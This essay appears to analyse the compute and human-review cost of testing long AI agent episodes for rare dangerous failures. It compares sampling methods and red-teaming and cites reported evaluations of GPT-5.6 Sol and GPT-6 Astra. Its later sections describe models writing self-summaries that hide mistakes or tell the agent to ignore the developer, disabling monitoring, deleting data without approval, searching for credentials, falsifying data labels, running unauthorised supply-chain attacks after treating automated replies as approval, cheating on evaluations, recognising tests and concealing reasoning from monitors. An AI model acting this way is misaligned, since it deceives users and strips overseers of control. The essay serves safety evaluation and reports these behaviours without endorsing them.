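Each step also tends to take more compute as an episode goes on, because the model has to process everything that came before. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens and the model processes the whole history again each time. It processes about 2.5 million tokens over 100 steps and 25 billion over 10,000, so an episode 100 times as long requires processing about 10,000 times as many tokens. In practice, software reduces this work by storing earlier computations, and agents reduce it by replacing old history with summaries. If the agent never keeps more than 100,000 tokens of history, 10,000 steps take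 at most about a billion tokens, but its later behaviour then depends on what it wrote in the summaries.

### What long episodes cost

Short agent tests are fairly cheap. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 episodes, or $1.84 each. At that price, 30,000 episodes would cost about $55,000. The software around the model also affects the cost. Another project found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks.

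Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the cost of a much longer episode. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had agents break into a fictional company's simulated network. The median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The test measured skill, but a safety test of the same length would cost about as much per episode. Running 30,000 episodes would cost $5 million and take 19 days with 1,000 agents in parallel. Lowering the bound to one in a million would cost $500 million.

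Judging the episodes adds to the cost of running them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies by workload. The monitor runs lightweight detectors on the model's activations at every token, then passes suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. With this method, the cost of judging rises with the length of the episode, and a 20% share would bring the $5 million test to about $6 million.

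The time people need to check flags may be a tighter limit. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one step in 100,000. In 30,000 clean episodes of 100 steps each, it will flag about 30. If the episodes are 10,000 steps long, it will flag about 2,900, and at two hours per check, one person would need around three years to review them. To keep the number of flagged episodes constant, the judge's error rate per step has to fall as episodes get longer.

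AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that saves compute by running more tests where results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise or stable enough. AISI built it because evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive, while faster model releases leave less time for tests. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the underlying method, which keeps every test item eligible for further sampling. This matters for rare events because a dangerous task can look safe in its first few runs. But adaptive stopping can't reduce the number of clean episodes needed to bound a rare event's rate.

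### How the methods scale

The table compares the estimation methods and red-teaming. "Proved" means the result follows mathematically from the stated conditions, which a real agent may not meet.

| Method | As the event becomes rarer | As episodes become longer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Episodes grow as 1/p (proved) | Steps grow as T for a fixed event probability, and stay constant for a fixed per-step rate (proved) |
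| Importance sampling | No growth with an ideal altered agent (proved); about 1,100 rollouts instead of 92 million for very rare words, before training costs (measured on text) | Exponential growth if the altered agent differs equally at every independent step (proved); much slower growth if it differs only where necessary (conjectured for real agents) |
| Splitting | Partial runs grow as (log 1/p)² with equal, independent stages (proved); twofold saving at about 1 in 80,000 (measured on text) | Roughly as T with a good progress score and a simulator that can save its state (conjectured) |
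| Red-teaming with a failure predictor | 33 episodes to a first failure instead of 110,000 (measured on a simulated humanoid) | Each attempt grows as T; effect on the number of attempts unknown |
| Red-teaming by language models | Attempts depend on the search and the elicitation probability, not directly on the natural rate (conjectured for very rare failures) | Each attempt grows as T unless the tester restarts from a saved state (conjectured) |

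The entry for splitting follows from the variance formula in the four-stage example. If each stage has probability 0.1, an event with probability 1 in 10,000 has four stages and an event with probability 1 in 100 million has eight. To keep the relative error at 19% with eight stages, the tester needs twice as many runs at each stage, so the total rises from 4,000 partial runs to 16,000. Direct sampling would need 2.8 billion episodes instead of 280,000.

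The exponential growth for importance sampling comes from weight degeneracy, which nobody has yet shown how to avoid in long agent episodes.

Uesato and colleagues tried two environments, and their failure predictor helped more in the one where failures were rarer. Direct sampling needed 110 times as many episodes to find the humanoid's first fall as to find the car's first crash, while sampling with the predictor needed only about seven times as many. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate took 46 times as many episodes as estimating the car's with direct sampling, and 20 times as many with the predictor. The car and the humanoid differ in much more than their failure rates, so these results don't establish how the number of episodes needed depends on rarity.

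A red-teamer can also spend the same budget on many prompts from a small model or on fewer, better prompts from a large one. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between the two models, and chose correctly 79% of the time in settings where the choice mattered, but their tests used short outputs. When a single episode by the target agent costs $168, the price of writing the prompt hardly matters, and the large model will usually be worth paying for.

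### How fast test episodes may have to lengthen

A test should last as long as the work the agent will do. The 50% time horizon is the usual measure of how long that work could be. It is the time humans take to do tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete has been doubling every few months, and that recent models have exceeded the earlier trend.

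The latest measurements are too uncertain for precise planning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures these horizons, found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model before GPT-6 Astra, depended heavily on how it treated cheating. According to R&D World, the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded them. METR considers none of these figures robust.

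If task length doubles every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress. At that pace, tasks would become eight times as long in a year. If the number of steps grew equally fast and the cost per step stayed the same, the $5 million test would cost $40 million a year later for the same bound on the event probability.

However, agents can take different numbers of steps on tasks that take humans the same time. In AISI's network test, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same goal in about a third of the time and for 39% of the price. A more efficient agent needs shorter tests for the same task, but people may respond by giving it longer tasks.

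Waiting time is harder to reduce than cost. A company with enough computers can run 30,000 episodes at once, but it can't finish a two-week episode in a day. Restarting from saved states helps only after some agent has reached those states. A developer who shortens the episodes may miss late failures and skills that appear only with more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the usual limits on compute changes how capable an agent appears and which tasks it can solve.

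### Failures that became less common

A more skilled agent can be safer because it may remember a restriction that a weaker agent forgets, or find a permitted route where a weaker one sees only a forbidden shortcut. Newer models also usually get more safety training, so a comparison between generations measures the combined effect of skill and safety training.

Agents write summaries for themselves when their history becomes too long, and some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used these to tell their continuation to hide mistakes. In one case, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected this kind of conduct in 2.15% of the monitored summaries in Sol's training and 0.27% of those in GPT-6 Astra's.

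That is an eightfold improvement per summary, but long episodes contain many summaries. If the chance is the same for every summary and independent between them, an episode with ten summaries has a 19.5% chance of including at least one such instruction at Sol's rate and a 2.7% chance at Astra's. With 80 summaries, Astra's figure also rises to about 19.5%, so the improvement would be cancelled if episodes became eight times as long in a year.

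OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Sol and Astra on 54,218 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent, with both models continuing each task from the same point in a simulation. A monitor flagged severe cases, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without approval, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

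The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor made no errors, this only puts an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such actions. The bound applies to the final turn of a task, because the simulation replaced only that turn.

In an unusually large test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 simulated research runs. Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo ran another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm false data would do, and found no false labels. The testing period lasted three days, so tens of thousands of runs are practical when tasks are short.

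### Failures that became more common

A more capable agent can also do harmful things that a weaker one couldn't. In AISI's network test, both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run and Sol never did. The Astra models were also able to exploit an unintended flaw in the network's router. If a forbidden action requires a skill that the old agent lacks, the old agent has zero probability of taking it, and its clean episodes, however many there are, give no evidence about how likely the new agent is to take it.

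Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a second AISI test, which measured unauthorised attacks. In a supply-chain attack, someone inserts malicious code into software that other people use. AISI gave the agents a difficult cyber challenge in a simulation that appeared to offer internet access, and checked whether they attacked targets outside the challenge. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

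Skill may account for part of the increase. An agent completes an attack only if it both attempts one and succeeds:

P(completed) = P(attempted) · P(successful | attempted)

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the average success rate on one set of cyber tasks rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. If the chance of completing a supply-chain attack rose by the same factor of 2.2, the 4.6-fold difference could be explained by Astra attempting attacks only about 2.1 times as often as Sol. This is only an illustration, because the tasks were different. To separate skill from willingness, AISI would have to publish the rate of attempts as well.

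Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that counted only requests for permission would have ranked Astra as the safest model.

Other failures may be new. Mediafax reports that an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions unrelated to its task into its own summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. Three weeks after the incident, OpenAI found 27 such summaries and saw no obvious reward to explain them. Hidden mistakes had become less common in the same model family.

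### Why these comparisons are not scaling laws

A scaling law relates a measured quantity to size, compute or capability across many models, and predicts results for models outside that set. The two main comparisons can't do this. If the same ratios held for the next model, hidden mistakes would fall to 0.03% of summaries, but completed attacks would rise to 135% of runs, which is impossible.

The comparisons also use different units. One counts summaries written during training, where the mix of tasks may have changed between models. The other counts whole runs in a situation that AISI designed to provoke attacks. The models differ in safety training as well as skill, so even a smooth trend wouldn't isolate the effect of capability.

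Changing the test can shift the measured rate of severe flags nearly as much as changing the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes an earlier simulation in which Sol's rate was 0.251%. In the comparison with Astra, Sol's rate was 0.135%. That difference is nearly as large as the one between Sol and Astra on the same tasks.

For supply-chain attacks, the wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. In an early version of AISI's test, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This 30-fold difference is much larger than the one between Astra and Sol in the later test.

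A comparison of more models shows no simple trend either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs in AISI's ordinary cyber evaluations, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

### Tests that capable agents recognise

Capability can also make each test episode less informative. In OpenAI's comparison on coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol across all tasks, and a similar 57% fewer on tasks where neither model voiced this suspicion. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced suspicion in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

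If the agent stated suspicion in 50.6% of episodes, a developer who counted only the other episodes would need to run about twice as many. The agent could still have unstated suspicions in the episodes that counted, and those may be the episodes with the least temptation.

The judge may also have less evidence. OpenAI found that Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than earlier models, and that telling it about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. If the judge's detection rate halves as a result, the developer needs twice as many clean episodes and may not notice the drop.

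### What developers disclose

OpenAI hasn't published how much compute its auditor agents use. It says its new security requirements for research caused "great cost and delays", without giving details.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was then still on hold while the company used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, and introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the company later suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and links the suspension to the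 risk of unauthorised attacks.

These delays show that the cost of safety work includes idle computers and postponed products as well as test episodes. They had several causes, including weak security, so we can't use them to estimate how long it takes to test for rare events.

The evidence OpenAI requires before release is harder to put into the cost model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development. Astra reached that level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI says its safeguards must cover both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. "Sufficiently minimized" doesn't specify an event probability, so an outsider can't work out how many clean episodes would satisfy the rule.

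### Whether safety effort has to grow faster than capability spending

With direct sampling, the cost of testing depends on how many events the developer is prepared to accept. Suppose an agent will run N episodes of T steps, and the developer wants an upper bound of E on the expected number of events. The bound on the event probability must then be E/N, which takes n = 3N/E clean test episodes. The share of test steps relative to deployed steps is

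nT / (NT) = 3/E

The ratio of test steps to deployment steps doesn't depend on the horizon or the size of the deployment. A developer who accepts 300 events over the deployment needs a test with 1% as many steps, and one who accepts only three needs a test as large as the deployment.

With E fixed, the amount of testing required therefore grows in proportion to deployment. It grows faster if each event also does more damage. If agents gain access to more important systems and the average event does ten times as much damage, a developer who wants to keep total damage constant has to reduce E tenfold, which raises the test's share of the steps from 1% to 10%.

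Frequent releases raise the share further. If six models each serve a sixth of the year's episodes and are each allowed a sixth of the accepted events, each needs the same bound on its event probability as a single model serving the whole year. The developer therefore has to run the full test six times, unless evidence from one model carries over to the next. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. AISI says that searching for failures that earlier models never showed is an open technical problem.

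In a statement quoted by IT-Online, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is the judgement of a company with access to unpublished evidence, but the statement gives no estimate of how much more safety work would be enough.

Automation might offset this growth. A monitor that stops 90% of events before they cause harm lets the developer accept ten times as many attempted events, so the test can be a tenth as large. If monitoring continues to use about 20% of inference compute, the compute it needs will grow in proportion to deployment. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and argues that its safeguards will then improve along with the models' capabilities. Better models can also build environments, look for failures and read transcripts, and AISI believes its methods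 for finding alignment failures can be scaled up substantially.

Automation has already reduced some of these costs. Zhou and colleagues' small red-teaming model did better than a much larger one at a fraction of the price, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's network test far more cheaply than its predecessor. But with direct sampling on a fixed budget, making episodes ten times cheaper tightens the bound on the failure rate only tenfold. Automated red-teaming can find failures with far fewer episodes, but it doesn't bound that rate.

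The monitor's benefit also depends on whether it catches the worst events. If it stops 90% of ordinary violations but only 10% of those in which the agent disguises its actions, the developer can accept ten times as many attempts at ordinary violations but only 11% more attempts at disguised ones. Astra's less revealing reasoning makes this a practical concern. If importance sampling or splitting worked as well on long episodes as it does in theory, the amount of testing needed could grow much more slowly than 1/p, but no published test has shown this for an agent that uses tools.
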